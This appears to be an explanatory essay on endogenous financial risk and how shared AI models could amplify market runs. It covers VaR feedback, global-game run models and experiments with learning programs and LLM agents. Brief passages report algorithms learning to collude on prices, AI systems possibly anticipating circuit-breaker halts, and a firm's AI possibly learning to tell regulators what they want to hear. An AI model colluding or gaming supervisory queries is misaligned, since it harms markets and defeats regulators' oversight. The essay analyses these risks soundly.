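# Endogenous risk, AI and shared optimization targets

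## What endogenous risk is and how a common risk limit creates it

Endogenous risk is risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, because its members react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Exogenous risk comes from shocks that originate outside the system, such as an earthquake that closes a stock exchange. When a fall in share prices forces investors to sell, their selling pushes prices down again, and the falls from the second onward are endogenous. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin introduced the term for financial markets. Danielsson has since applied it, with Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, to markets in which AI systems make decisions. One worry there is a "risk monoculture", a shared view of risk that leads outwardly different institutions to similar decisions. It is less clear whether the idea applies to any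 setting where many AI systems optimize against the same measure.

### Two conditions

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (manuscript 2002, published 2003) argue that markets suffer from both exogenous and endogenous risk, and that endogenous risk does the most damage. They say it appears wherever individuals both react to their environment and affect it through their actions.

Even a market full of traders who disagree about everything meets both conditions. But when traders disagree, one person's sale tends to be matched by another's purchase, so the effects on the price largely cancel. The Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics that takes endogenous risk as its guiding idea, says that in normal times the same event prompts some people to buy and others to sell. Danielsson and Shin think a trader can treat risk as exogenous in such a market without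 much harm. The conditions start to matter when a prevailing orthodoxy has led many traders into similar positions or strategies, because then their reactions add up. Institutions that react alike to one measure of risk are therefore the leading case of endogenous risk, though the definition also covers other cases.

Danielsson and Shin explain the difference by comparing roulette with poker. In roulette, bets don't affect where the ball lands, so a gambler can estimate the odds from past spins. In poker, the outcome depends on what the other players do, and they are watching the gambler too. Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk management treats markets like roulette. It estimates probabilities from past prices and assumes that neither the forecast nor the trades based on it affect prices.

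### The Millennium Bridge

Danielsson and Shin's best-known illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments swayed so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months. A person walking pushes sideways with a force of only about 25 newtons, left and then right, roughly once a second. Among thousands of people walking at random, these pushes ought to cancel out, which is presumably why the engineers at Arup had not allowed for them. But when a bridge moves, everyone on it shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. That pushes the bridge further, and they shift again. Danielsson and Shin conclude that, with enough people on the deck and a gust of wind to start the movement, the probability that a thousand random walkers end up in step is close to one. Arup later found a threshold in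 tests. Each person added, up to 156, increased the movement only slightly, but with ten more the wobble grew much faster.

Later research has changed this account. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed reports on almost 30 bridges that crowds had set swaying and found little evidence that people had synchronised their footsteps. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge.

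Their own explanation is based on damping, a structure's capacity to absorb its vibrations. When two people walk with mirrored gaits, their sideways pushes cancel. But if the deck shifts left while their feet are planted, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less, while the other's leans over more and pushes harder. The net force points in the direction the bridge is already moving, so on average each walker slightly reduces the bridge's damping. If the bridge starts with damping c and each pedestrian removes s, the total is c − Ns, which reaches zero at N = c/s people. Beyond that number, the swing grows exponentially. Belykh and colleagues simulated three models of walking, one of which rules out synchronized steps, and in all three the large swings began at about the point where total damping reached zero. In the models that allowed people to fall into step, they did so after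 the large swings began.

Both conditions still hold, since the walkers still react to the deck and still move it, but the claim that lockstep drives the loop does not. Feedback can start before the walkers synchronize, as long as they tend, on average, to push the way the bridge is moving. For markets this is only an analogy (Belykh and colleagues suggest that some economic cycles may work similarly, but do not test it). If the analogy is right, though, diversity offers less protection than Danielsson and Shin imply. Traders with different models and different timing can still add to a fall in prices, provided that a lower price makes them sell on balance.

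### The crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance, a trading method for capping a fund's losses, gave the American stock market that tendency. Instead of buying put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price, a fund imitated them by shifting between shares and cash. As the share price falls, the value of a put becomes more sensitive to each further fall, so the fund has to sell more shares to keep up the imitation. When the price rises, it has to buy. Danielsson and Shin call this a "sell cheap, buy dear" strategy, and it does no harm as long as the fund is small relative to the market.

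By October 1987 the funds were no longer small. Danielsson and Shin estimate that formal portfolio insurance programs held around $100 billion, about 3% of the value of the market. Share prices fell by about 10% from Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October. According to their models, the funds should have made about $12 billion of sales by then, but they had made only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday the 19th, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

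The $12 billion comes from the official inquiry by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). It is a minimum, equal to 20% of $60 billion, the low end of the inquiry's $60 to $90 billion range for assets under portfolio insurance. The essay's $100 billion is above that range. The inquiry also found a second loop. Aggressive traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind, and sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Each insurer's plan relied on finding buyers when it needed them, which failed once "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

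There is good evidence that a common selling rule fed the crash, but weaker evidence that it accounts for most of the fall. Programs run by three portfolio insurers made up just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares sold on the New York Stock Exchange that Monday. In the futures market, the insurers' share was over 40% of volume, excluding market makers' own trades. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) adds other causes, including record demands for collateral and order systems so overloaded that investors did not know whether their trades had gone through. Carlson also cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October, a week before the crash, which reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

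In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its many imitators were using borrowed money to make similar trades, mostly bets that the prices of closely related bonds would converge. When prices moved against them, lenders demanded more collateral, and the sales that followed pushed prices further in the same direction.

### Value-at-Risk and forced selling

A more ordinary rule can have the same effect. Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a small stated probability over a set period. A bank with a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one day in twenty. If the bank has to keep its VaR no higher than its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders suffer any, this limits the assets it can hold. With VaR at 10% of assets, capital of 10 supports assets of up to 100.

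In an invented example, ten banks each hold assets of 100, funded with capital of 10 and debt of 90, and each must keep its assets at ten times its capital. Every 100 of assets sold lowers the price by 1%. Bad news from outside then lowers the price by 2%, so each bank's assets fall to 98 and its capital to 8. Capital of 8 supports only 80 of assets, so each bank sells 18. Together they sell 180, which lowers the price by a further 1.8%. This reduces their capital again, so each bank sells about 13 more, then about 7.7, and so on in shrinking amounts. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 6.4%, including the 2% caused by the news, and each bank has lost about half its capital.

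If only one bank follows the same rule and the other nine don't trade, the same news leads to a total fall of about 2.2%.

The number of banks matters much as the number of pedestrians did on the bridge. A bank at ten times leverage has to sell nine times whatever it loses, so with N banks the first round of selling lowers the price by 0.09 × N times the original shock. That is 0.9 times the shock for ten banks and 1.08 times for twelve, so with twelve banks the first round of selling lowers the price more than the shock itself did.

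The example understates the selling because it holds VaR at 10% of assets throughout, whereas in practice estimates of VaR rise when prices become more volatile. Had the estimate risen to 12.5% after the news, capital of 8 would have supported only 64 of assets, and each bank would have sold 34 in the first round instead of 18. With VaR at 10%, a 2% rise in price would make each bank buy 18. Economists call such a rule procyclical, meaning that it amplifies booms and busts.

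### A model of the loop

The ten banks follow their rule blindly, but *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) presents a model in which everyone understands the market perfectly and the amplification still happens. The full solution is in an earlier working paper, *Balance sheet capacity and endogenous risk* (2011).

The model has two groups. Financial institutions try to make as much profit as they can and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average return but not about how much returns vary. Their only constraint is that VaR may not exceed capital. The other group, value investors, buy more when the price is low relative to what they think the asset is worth, and random news keeps changing that opinion. Because the institutions are assumed to be risk-neutral, any caution they show must come from the VaR limit. When losses make the limit bind, they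 cut their holdings just as frightened investors would. An observer would conclude that their appetite for risk had changed, although their preferences had stayed the same.

In the model, leverage (assets divided by capital) equals 1/VaR, with VaR measured per dollar of assets. A VaR of 10% allows leverage of ten, and a VaR of 5% allows twenty. VaR rises with volatility, the size of typical price swings, so institutions can borrow more in calm markets and have to shrink in turbulent ones.

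That makes volatility circular. What the institutions believe about volatility determines their VaR, and so how much they can hold. How much they hold, and how sharply they must adjust when their capital changes, determines how far prices move when news arrives, which is the actual volatility. Danielsson and colleagues look for the fixed point, the level of volatility which, if everyone believes in it, comes true. They show that there is a single closed-form solution. With their parameters it is

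σ(V) = 0.4 × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w), where w = 12.5/V.

Here σ is volatility, V is the total capital of the financial institutions, w is the size of the value investors relative to that capital, and Ei is the exponential integral. The 0.4 is fundamental volatility, the 40% a year that news alone would cause if the institutions did not exist.

With capital at 19, which Danielsson and colleagues treat as a medium level, the formula gives volatility of about 13%. The institutions have room under their limits and buy when others sell, so volatility is much lower than the news alone would produce. As capital falls, volatility rises, passing 40% when capital is a little above 9 and peaking at about 59% near 4. It then falls back to 40% as capital approaches zero, because institutions with no capital hold nothing they could sell. The same institutions under the same rule therefore reduce volatility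 at medium capital and increase it at low capital. At low capital, even their demand curve slopes upward, because a fall in price reduces their capital and tightens the limit, which makes them sell.

The loop also creates correlation between assets whose underlying news is unrelated. Danielsson and colleagues show this in their model with two such risky assets, both held by the same institutions. When losses on one asset tighten the risk limit, the institutions sell the other as well, and the two prices fall together. A fund that had spread its money across both assets for safety would lose that protection when it most needed it. Danielsson and colleagues point out that correlations and volatilities in real stock markets tend to rise together. This is consistent with the model, although other common influences on share prices could produce the same pattern.

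### Safe parts and an unsafe system

After taking losses, each institution in the model has less capital to support risk, so it sells assets to reduce its risk, as a careful supervisor would want. The sale makes the seller safer but causes a small loss for everyone else who holds the asset, and a rule applied to one institution at a time accounts only for the first effect. Danielsson and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to believe that a system must be safe if each institution in it is safe. Danielsson and Shin were among the economists who had made the same objection in 2001 to Basel II, the international rules on bank capital.

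Regulators have sometimes acted as if they agreed. To protect them against a falling market, British life insurers were required to show that they could stay solvent after a further 25% fall. The authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the regulator diluted it in the summer of 2002, when share prices were falling again. Danielsson and Shin read the second step as an attempt to prevent forced sales of shares, which would have made the market fall further.

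Holding more capital helps, but only if institutions may use it. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate this with a story from Charles Goodhart, the economist known for Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A traveler arrives in a town late at night and finds one taxi at the station, but the driver refuses the fare because local regulations require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Danielsson and colleagues favor capital buffers that grow in booms and that banks can draw down in a slump, but they warn that traders' internal limits and lenders' collateral demands would still tighten in a downturn.

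The same circularity undermines the forecasts behind the limits. Most risk models take prices as given and estimate volatility from the recent past. Danielsson and colleagues think this is harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days. But calm prices come partly from well-capitalized institutions absorbing shocks, and a model fitted to those prices has no information about what happens when the institutions start selling. Its low risk estimates permit more leverage, which builds up the positions that will later unwind. In the crisis, the model then treats the effects of forced selling as a lasting feature of the assets and overstates the risk. More data would be of limited help, because Danielsson and colleagues count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with different causes.

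### How much weight the model can bear

The results are proofs about a simplified market. Danielsson and colleagues chose their parameters roughly, to resemble the daily returns of fairly risky shares, and left statistical estimation to later work. They report that almost any other parameters give curves of the same shape. This supports the direction of the effects but is little evidence of their size, so the 40% and 59% are illustrations. Danielsson and colleagues also switched off every channel except the risk limit to isolate its effect, so the model cannot show how important the limit is compared with the other channels.

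Mizrach (2013), in *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, compared the investment banks Bear Stearns, which collapsed in March 2008, and Goldman Sachs, which survived, and found no trend in VaR at either until the crisis was well under way. The VaR limit does not seem to have been binding at Bear Stearns until the bank began shedding assets in the summer of 2007. Mizrach considered this consistent with the model but not enough to explain the failure, and pointed instead to off-balance-sheet entities, assets that were hard to value, and the sudden loss of short-term funding. Mizrach also doubted that this model, or most others at the time, could yet explain why trouble in the relatively small subprime mortgage market raised volatility so steeply.

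## How Danielsson and his coauthors apply the idea to AI in finance

In a November 2017 column, *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*, Danielsson argued that AI would be good at managing the everyday risks of a single bank, where the rules are clear and data is plentiful, but could make the financial system less stable. One reason was that AI favors standardized, best-performing models, which resemble each other. If banks come to assess risk in similar ways, they will also make similar trades. Danielsson expected "lower volatility but fatter tails", meaning smaller everyday price swings but a greater chance of extreme losses.

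In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2021) argue that machine learning can measure exogenous risk well because past prices supply many similar events to learn from. Endogenous risk is harder to measure because it builds up unseen and becomes visible in crises, which hit a typical rich country about once in 43 years and are different each time. Banks and regulators also change their behavior after each crisis, so the old data no longer describes the current system.

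Neither work contains a formal model of AI in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) present one in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, which the *Journal of Financial Stability* published in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from August (Danielsson, 2026), keeps the argument and adds more on cyberattacks. An attack is an exogenous shock, but Danielsson thinks the damage depends on the state of the financial system when it hits. An attack that would be a costly nuisance on a calm day could have deepened the crisis on 16 March 2020, when investors were already scrambling for cash.

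### Risk monoculture

In a risk monoculture, a pension fund and a hedge fund may sell the same assets on the same day, even though they invest for different purposes. Danielsson and his coauthors expect AI to produce a monoculture mainly because it is expensive. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that only the largest institutions can afford to build leading AI systems, so most will buy from a handful of vendors. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) describes "dual oligopolies", with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek supplying models, and Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P supplying financial data. Firms also copy whatever works, and most give their systems the same objective, profit. Danielsson thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would not help much, because their developers train them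 on much the same data.

All this is evidence of common ingredients, which need not lead to common decisions. The same AI model could give opposite advice to a bank with plenty of cash and a bank about to run out. Human finance is not very diverse either, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in a report, also called *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. Financiers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half the market for risk management systems. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may make this herding worse. Danielsson says that humans are more varied than AI and therefore more stabilizing, but the argument depends on how much more varied they are, which he does not measure.

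Cecchetti and colleagues also worry that a flaw in a shared model, or a corrupted data update, could make many institutions go wrong at once. This common failure would become endogenous risk only if the institutions' reactions, such as selling, worsened the conditions the others were reacting to.

### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is exposure that is greatest when the danger is greatest. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of margins, the deposits that traders put up against possible losses. If an AI system underestimates an asset's risk and sets the margin too low, traders can take larger positions in that asset.

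Their larger worry is that banks will trust AI too much. An AI system does simple, repetitive tasks well, so a bank gives it harder ones, and competition discourages the bank from keeping a person in charge of each decision. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. For AI, that job would be handling a crisis, when the bank would rely on the system most and it would be least reliable.

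The 2017 column went further and said that AI cannot reason about outcomes it has not seen. That is too strong for today's models, which can draw on economic theory and written accounts of past crises as well as price data. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument. In a crisis, the right decision depends on what politicians, central bankers and other banks will do, and Danielsson suspects that they don't know this beforehand themselves.

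Human risk managers also lack this information. The added danger from AI therefore depends on whether people trust it more than they would trust a human with the same record. Cecchetti and colleagues report research suggesting that people are slow to trust algorithms, then trust them blindly, and quickly abandon them after seeing an error. If many banks relied on the same system, a sudden loss of trust in it could start a run.

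### The run-or-stay model

In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, each investor must choose after a shock whether to stay or to run by selling assets or withdrawing funds. Staying costs c, for example the cost of financing a position, and pays b if there is no crisis. An investor who stays therefore gains b − c if there is no crisis and loses c if there is one. Running pays zero either way. A crisis occurs when the share of investors who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. If θ is 0.4, a crisis occurs when at least 40% of investors run.

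Running becomes more attractive as more of the others run, so the investors' choices are strategic complements. If everyone knew that θ was 0.4, the investors could all stay or all run. Each would do what they expected the others to do, and either expectation, if shared, would prove correct.

To get a single answer, Danielsson and Uthemann use a method that Shin developed with the economist Stephen Morris, called a global game. Each investor sees θ with a small private error and runs if the reading is below some cutoff. An investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the others have seen better or worse news, and so treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If resilience is at its critical level θ*, the chance that too few run to cause a crisis is also θ*. Staying is then worth θ*b − c on average. At the cutoff this must equal zero,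 the value of running, so

θ* = c/b.

A crisis happens when resilience is below θ*, so a higher threshold makes the system more fragile. If c is half of b, every system with resilience below 0.5 fails, including many that would have survived if investors had stayed.

#### Sharper private signals

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI processes information better than people do, which makes the private errors smaller. Smaller errors leave the threshold at c/b but change how many investors run.

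Suppose investors run when their reading of resilience falls below a threshold of 0.5, and their readings are spread evenly up to 0.1 either side of the truth. If true resilience is 0.55, a quarter of investors get a reading below 0.5 and run needlessly. If it is 0.45, three quarters run. If AI cuts the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45. Crises are as frequent as before, but partial runs have almost disappeared.

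#### Common signals

Investors may also see a public signal, such as a news report or a market price. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Christian Hellwig's (2002) result that several outcomes become possible again when public information is precise enough relative to private information. Investors can use the public signal to coordinate on running or staying because each knows that the others have seen it too.

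Danielsson and Uthemann bring similarity into the model by arguing that AI systems give more weight to common information than people do, because they share data, designs and objectives. They don't derive this claim from the model or measure it. It also conflicts with their first mechanism, because more precise private signals make public information relatively less precise, which makes the condition for several possible outcomes harder to meet. AI could therefore increase or reduce the danger of a self-fulfilling run, depending on whether it improves public or private information more.

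#### Speed

The last mechanism gives AI an advantage in getting out. A person who tries to run succeeds only with probability p, and otherwise ends up in the same position as someone who stayed. An AI system always succeeds. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

The term in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 with no AI, 0.40 when half of investors are AI systems, and 0.50 when all are. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% to 50%.

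These numbers are only illustrations, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how slow people are. If people's attempts succeeded 90% of the time, full adoption of AI would raise the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50. If their attempts always succeeded, adopting AI would not change the threshold.

The formula has no term for how similar the AI systems are. A hundred fast systems from a hundred vendors would raise the threshold as much as a hundred copies of one system, and faster human traders would raise it too. So the model's clearest result about AI and fragility is about speed rather than monoculture. The argument about monoculture rests on Hellwig's theorem and on the premise about how AI systems weigh information.

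Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a race to the exit, but the model doesn't include one. Everyone chooses once, and running pays zero however many others run, so nobody gains by going first, as they would in real markets. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. Danielsson cites this case in the 2026 slides to argue that AI systems will try to run as fast as possible, and that crises which used to take days or weeks will take minutes or hours. The claim is plausible, but the model doesn't include time, so it cannot show how much faster a crisis would be.

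### Calmer days and worse extremes

AI can also stabilize a market. If a shock looks manageable, the profitable response is to stay invested, or even to buy what others are selling in a panic. In his 2025 column *AI and stability*, Danielsson expects AI systems to reach that conclusion quickly and together, which would keep prices from falling further. If the shock looks fatal, they would sell just as quickly and in unison.

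The example with sharper signals supports part of this prediction, since needless selling disappears above the threshold and runs become complete below it. It does not show that crises become more frequent, and the model does not measure how bad a crisis is. Risk limits produced a similar pattern in the earlier model as institutions' capital ran down.

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that central banks could mistake the calm for safety, because the banks' monitoring relies heavily on visible market conditions. The same problem makes the prediction hard to test, since a long quiet period would fit both the researchers' view and the view that AI had made markets safer.

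### Coordination through market moves

In an essay that the Systemic Risk Centre published in September 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann describe how AI systems might coordinate without exchanging messages. One bank's system reacts to signs of stress by selling. Other systems detect the sales, treat them as evidence of trouble, and sell too. Their sales then look like further evidence. The term for this in the 2026 slides is "stigmergic coordination", which comes from biology and describes how insects such as ants coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings.

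This is endogenous risk in the original sense, and human traders also create it when they draw conclusions from one another's moves. AI would make the loop more dangerous if it reacted faster, or if many systems interpreted the same move in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann add that vendors may retrain their models at around the same time, so even systems from different vendors could change their conclusions at the same time. False news could also start the loop. Danielsson suggests that a convincing fake report of a failing bank could start a run before anyone had time to check it.

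If the systems keep learning from market data, each system's trades become part of what the others learn from. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann cite experiments by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned on their own to keep prices above the competitive level. The experiments are good evidence that algorithms can learn to coordinate through prices alone, but they tested a pricing game, and a financial crisis offers far fewer chances to learn by repetition. The run-or-stay model doesn't settle whether AI systems could learn to coordinate in a crisis, because its investors choose without first seeing one another's choices.

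### Is AI just one more technology?

Some commentators see AI as the latest of many technologies that changed finance without changing what makes it unstable. There is some historical support for this view. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the delay in news between the London and New York markets from about ten days to almost nothing, a bigger change in speed than most later inventions brought.

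Danielsson replies that earlier technologies informed human decisions, whereas AI makes decisions itself. This can't be the whole difference, since high-frequency trading programs were already buying and selling within fractions of a second without human approval. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore contrast AI with these programs, which usually pursue a simple objective in one security or a few closely related ones. AI systems can pursue broader objectives across many markets and change their strategies as they learn.

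Danielsson and Uthemann say that simple trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, by withdrawing from trading at the same time. They say that circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, have helped contain such episodes, but fear that AI systems could anticipate a halt and shift to other markets. Switching the AI off might not work either, because by then a bank may depend on it to function.

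Cecchetti and colleagues are less alarmed about speed, noting that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, with prices recovering quickly and few institutions affected. This may be because a crash lasting minutes ends before lenders demand more collateral or banks have to shrink. Cecchetti and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that AI could remove that protection by speeding up the rest of the system. If so, the bank treasury, which manages cash and funding, may be a more relevant place to look than the trading desk. Danielsson says treasuries are already among the largest users of AI in banks.

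Cecchetti and colleagues list the difficulty of monitoring AI first among its dangerous features, followed by the concentration of providers and the uniformity of models, with speed fifth. The order mainly reflects how many kinds of systemic risk each feature contributes to, and they say it does not measure severity. Still, they give uniformity more prominence than speed, whereas the threshold in Danielsson and Uthemann's formula depends on speed.

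They also conclude that existing regulatory tools are "likely sufficient" if regulators recalibrate them, for example by adjusting capital and liquidity requirements and using circuit breakers more widely. But they concede that model uniformity and the concentration of providers may require changes beyond the current framework. Their judgment is based on developments up to autumn 2025. They differ less from Danielsson and Uthemann than it first appears, since both say AI worsens familiar weaknesses such as debt and sudden needs for cash.

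### What the authorities could do

Danielsson and Uthemann's most direct remedy is for central banks to lend automatically once markets reach a preset level of stress. They argue that a committee could not respond in time to a crisis that lasts only minutes, and that AI systems will be more likely to take part in a run if they predict that help won't arrive in time.

They do not include such lending in their equations, but adding it is easy. If the central bank committed to replacing the money that the first tenth of investors withdraw, and everyone knew this in advance, the threshold in the example above would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 under full adoption of AI. That would cancel the increase caused by moving from half to full adoption.

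Traders could exploit a known trigger. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann had themselves warned in 2021 that an official AI system with fixed, transparent objectives would create visible trigger points around which traders could coordinate. Similarly, Cecchetti and colleagues cite research finding that price swings grow sharply when a market nears the level at which a circuit breaker would halt trading. A promise of rescue may also encourage banks to take more risk beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann would require borrowers to pledge collateral, valued at a discount, but they don't model how much that would help.

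Danielsson and Uthemann also propose connecting the authorities' AI directly to the AI of private firms. A regulator's system would query each firm's system about how it would respond to a shock, add up the responses, calculate their effect on the market, and then repeat the query under the new conditions. The Bank of England ran a slower exercise of this kind with financial firms in 2024, and the proposed version would run more rounds, much faster. Repeating the rounds is a sensible way to look for endogenous risk, because a single round would miss the firms' reactions to one another. The answers would be useful only if the systems behaved the same way in a real crisis, and a firm's AI might learn to give the answers that regulators like.

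Danielsson and Uthemann also want a registry in which financial institutions record the AI they use for critical functions. It would show how many banks depend on the same vendor without adding new connections between the banks. Their formula suggests that the registry should also record how quickly each system can sell assets or withdraw funds.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that the authorities acquire AI as capable as the private sector's. They expect authorities to rely on outside vendors, because they doubt that most could afford to build it themselves. They also suggest that authorities in several countries could train a single system through federated learning, in which each keeps its data and shares only the trained model's parameters. They argue that sharing designs and parameters would reduce private firms' speed advantage and dampen booms and busts. Acquiring such AI is the hardest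 of their proposals to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because shared designs are also one of their explanations for monoculture.

Danielsson accepts much of this objection in the 2026 slides, which describe supervisors as likely to end up "behind and inside the monoculture at once". A supervisor is supposed to combine information from many firms and find dangers that no single firm can see. If it uses the same model as the firms, it may miss what they miss and then take their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong. Cecchetti and colleagues say supervisors should ideally develop their own AI infrastructure, and suggest pooling resources to pay for it. Danielsson names one authority that has its own platform, the Bank of Korea, which runs it on a Korean model.

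## What experiments with AI investors have found

AI investors could all sell at once for several reasons. In herding, each one sets aside its own information and copies the others. In collusion, they coordinate because it makes all of them richer. In correlated response, they act alike without copying or coordinating, because they share a design or read the same news. A risk monoculture would produce this last behavior. Most experiments so far test only one of these behaviors, so a finding that AI systems don't herd, for example, is weak evidence about whether they would respond alike.

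### A run on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, let AI programs play investors in a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and runs from 0.4 to 1. But the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W others redeem, staying pays

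2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

Whatever the others do, redeeming is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.77. In between, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays more as long as fewer than 20 of the other 29 redeem. As in the run-or-stay model, everyone could stay or everyone could redeem.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learning program starts with no information about the payoffs. For each level of θ, it keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying, and it usually picks the action with the higher score. Otherwise it picks at random, which it does often at first and then less and less. After each choice, it moves the chosen action's score a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. Anand and colleagues trained 30 of these programs together for 500,000 rounds,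 and repeated the training 25 times.

With certain payoffs, the programs all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added default risk by making θ the probability that investors who stay get paid. This left the average payoff unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. Instead, the programs kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

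#### The hot stove effect

The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying then pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. Each default cuts the program's score for staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a streak is rare, but training is long. After one, the program redeems, and when it redeems it doesn't learn what staying would have paid. It can correct the mistake only by staying at random, which it rarely does late in training.

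Part of this comes from a flaw that every program shares, rather than from endogenous risk. Above 0.77, other investors' redemptions can't make redeeming the better choice, so a program that redeems there has learned the wrong choice. Feedback probably makes this worse, because each redemption reduces what the others earn by staying, which lowers their scores too. In a version where all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, the point at which the programs switched to staying rose from about 0.85 to about 0.95.

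The result also depends on how much investors lose in a default and how fast the programs learn. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the programs no longer redeemed above 0.77. Slower learning delayed the drift toward redeeming, and in the slowest case the experiment ended before the drift occurred. A real firm might well notice that its program was abandoning good investments after bad luck. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared learning rule can lead programs to respond in the same harmful way, but weak evidence about how likely such runs are in practice.

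This kind of run is different from algorithmic collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that also learn by trial and error, and found that they learned to coordinate their trades and earn more than they would in a competitive market. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of their own experiment, Anand and colleagues call collusion a "win-win" for the programs and the run a "lose-lose". A regulator looking for suspiciously high profits would therefore miss the run, though it might catch the collusion.

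#### Identical models, different choices

Anand and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528, all given the same prompt. Default risk made almost no difference to the copies' decisions, because they compared average payoffs. The copies almost always gave the exact number of redemptions that would make staying invested a mistake.

But the copies split when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected the group to play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or guarded against the worst case. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one of these approaches. Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, and they attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs. Fewer copies redeemed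 when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund.

The copies' beliefs converged when Anand and colleagues hid θ and gave each copy a private reading of it, with an error of up to 0.05. All 30 expected the others to redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, and followed the same rule themselves. But their readings differed, so at θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed. With errors of at most 0.01, the switch from everyone redeeming to everyone staying was much sharper.

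Danielsson and Uthemann's run-or-stay model predicts this result when private information improves, and the result is the most direct experimental support for that part of their argument. But some of the copies recognized the problem as a global game and may have been applying a textbook solution, so the result may not show much about how AI would behave in a less familiar situation.

The split shows that copies of the same model don't always make the same decision. But each copy decided only once, without seeing what the others did, so the experiment can't show what happens after the first redemptions become visible.

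### Runs that unfold over time

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 depositors, all using the same language model, choose over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. The bank sold assets at a discount when it ran short of cash, and the depositors saw the state of its finances after each round, so earlier withdrawals could affect later decisions. Both conditions for endogenous risk therefore held. Across seven recent models, the bank failed in 77% of trials, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed.

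The outcome depended heavily on the model. The bank failed in all five trials with four of the seven models, including both of OpenAI's, and survived all five with DeepSeek's. If many firms relied on one model, the choice of model would therefore matter a great deal. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank could easily survive or fail, so the 77% failure rate is not a forecast. They didn't test groups that mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether a variety of models would have been safer. The failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members committed to stay.

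### Do language models follow the crowd?

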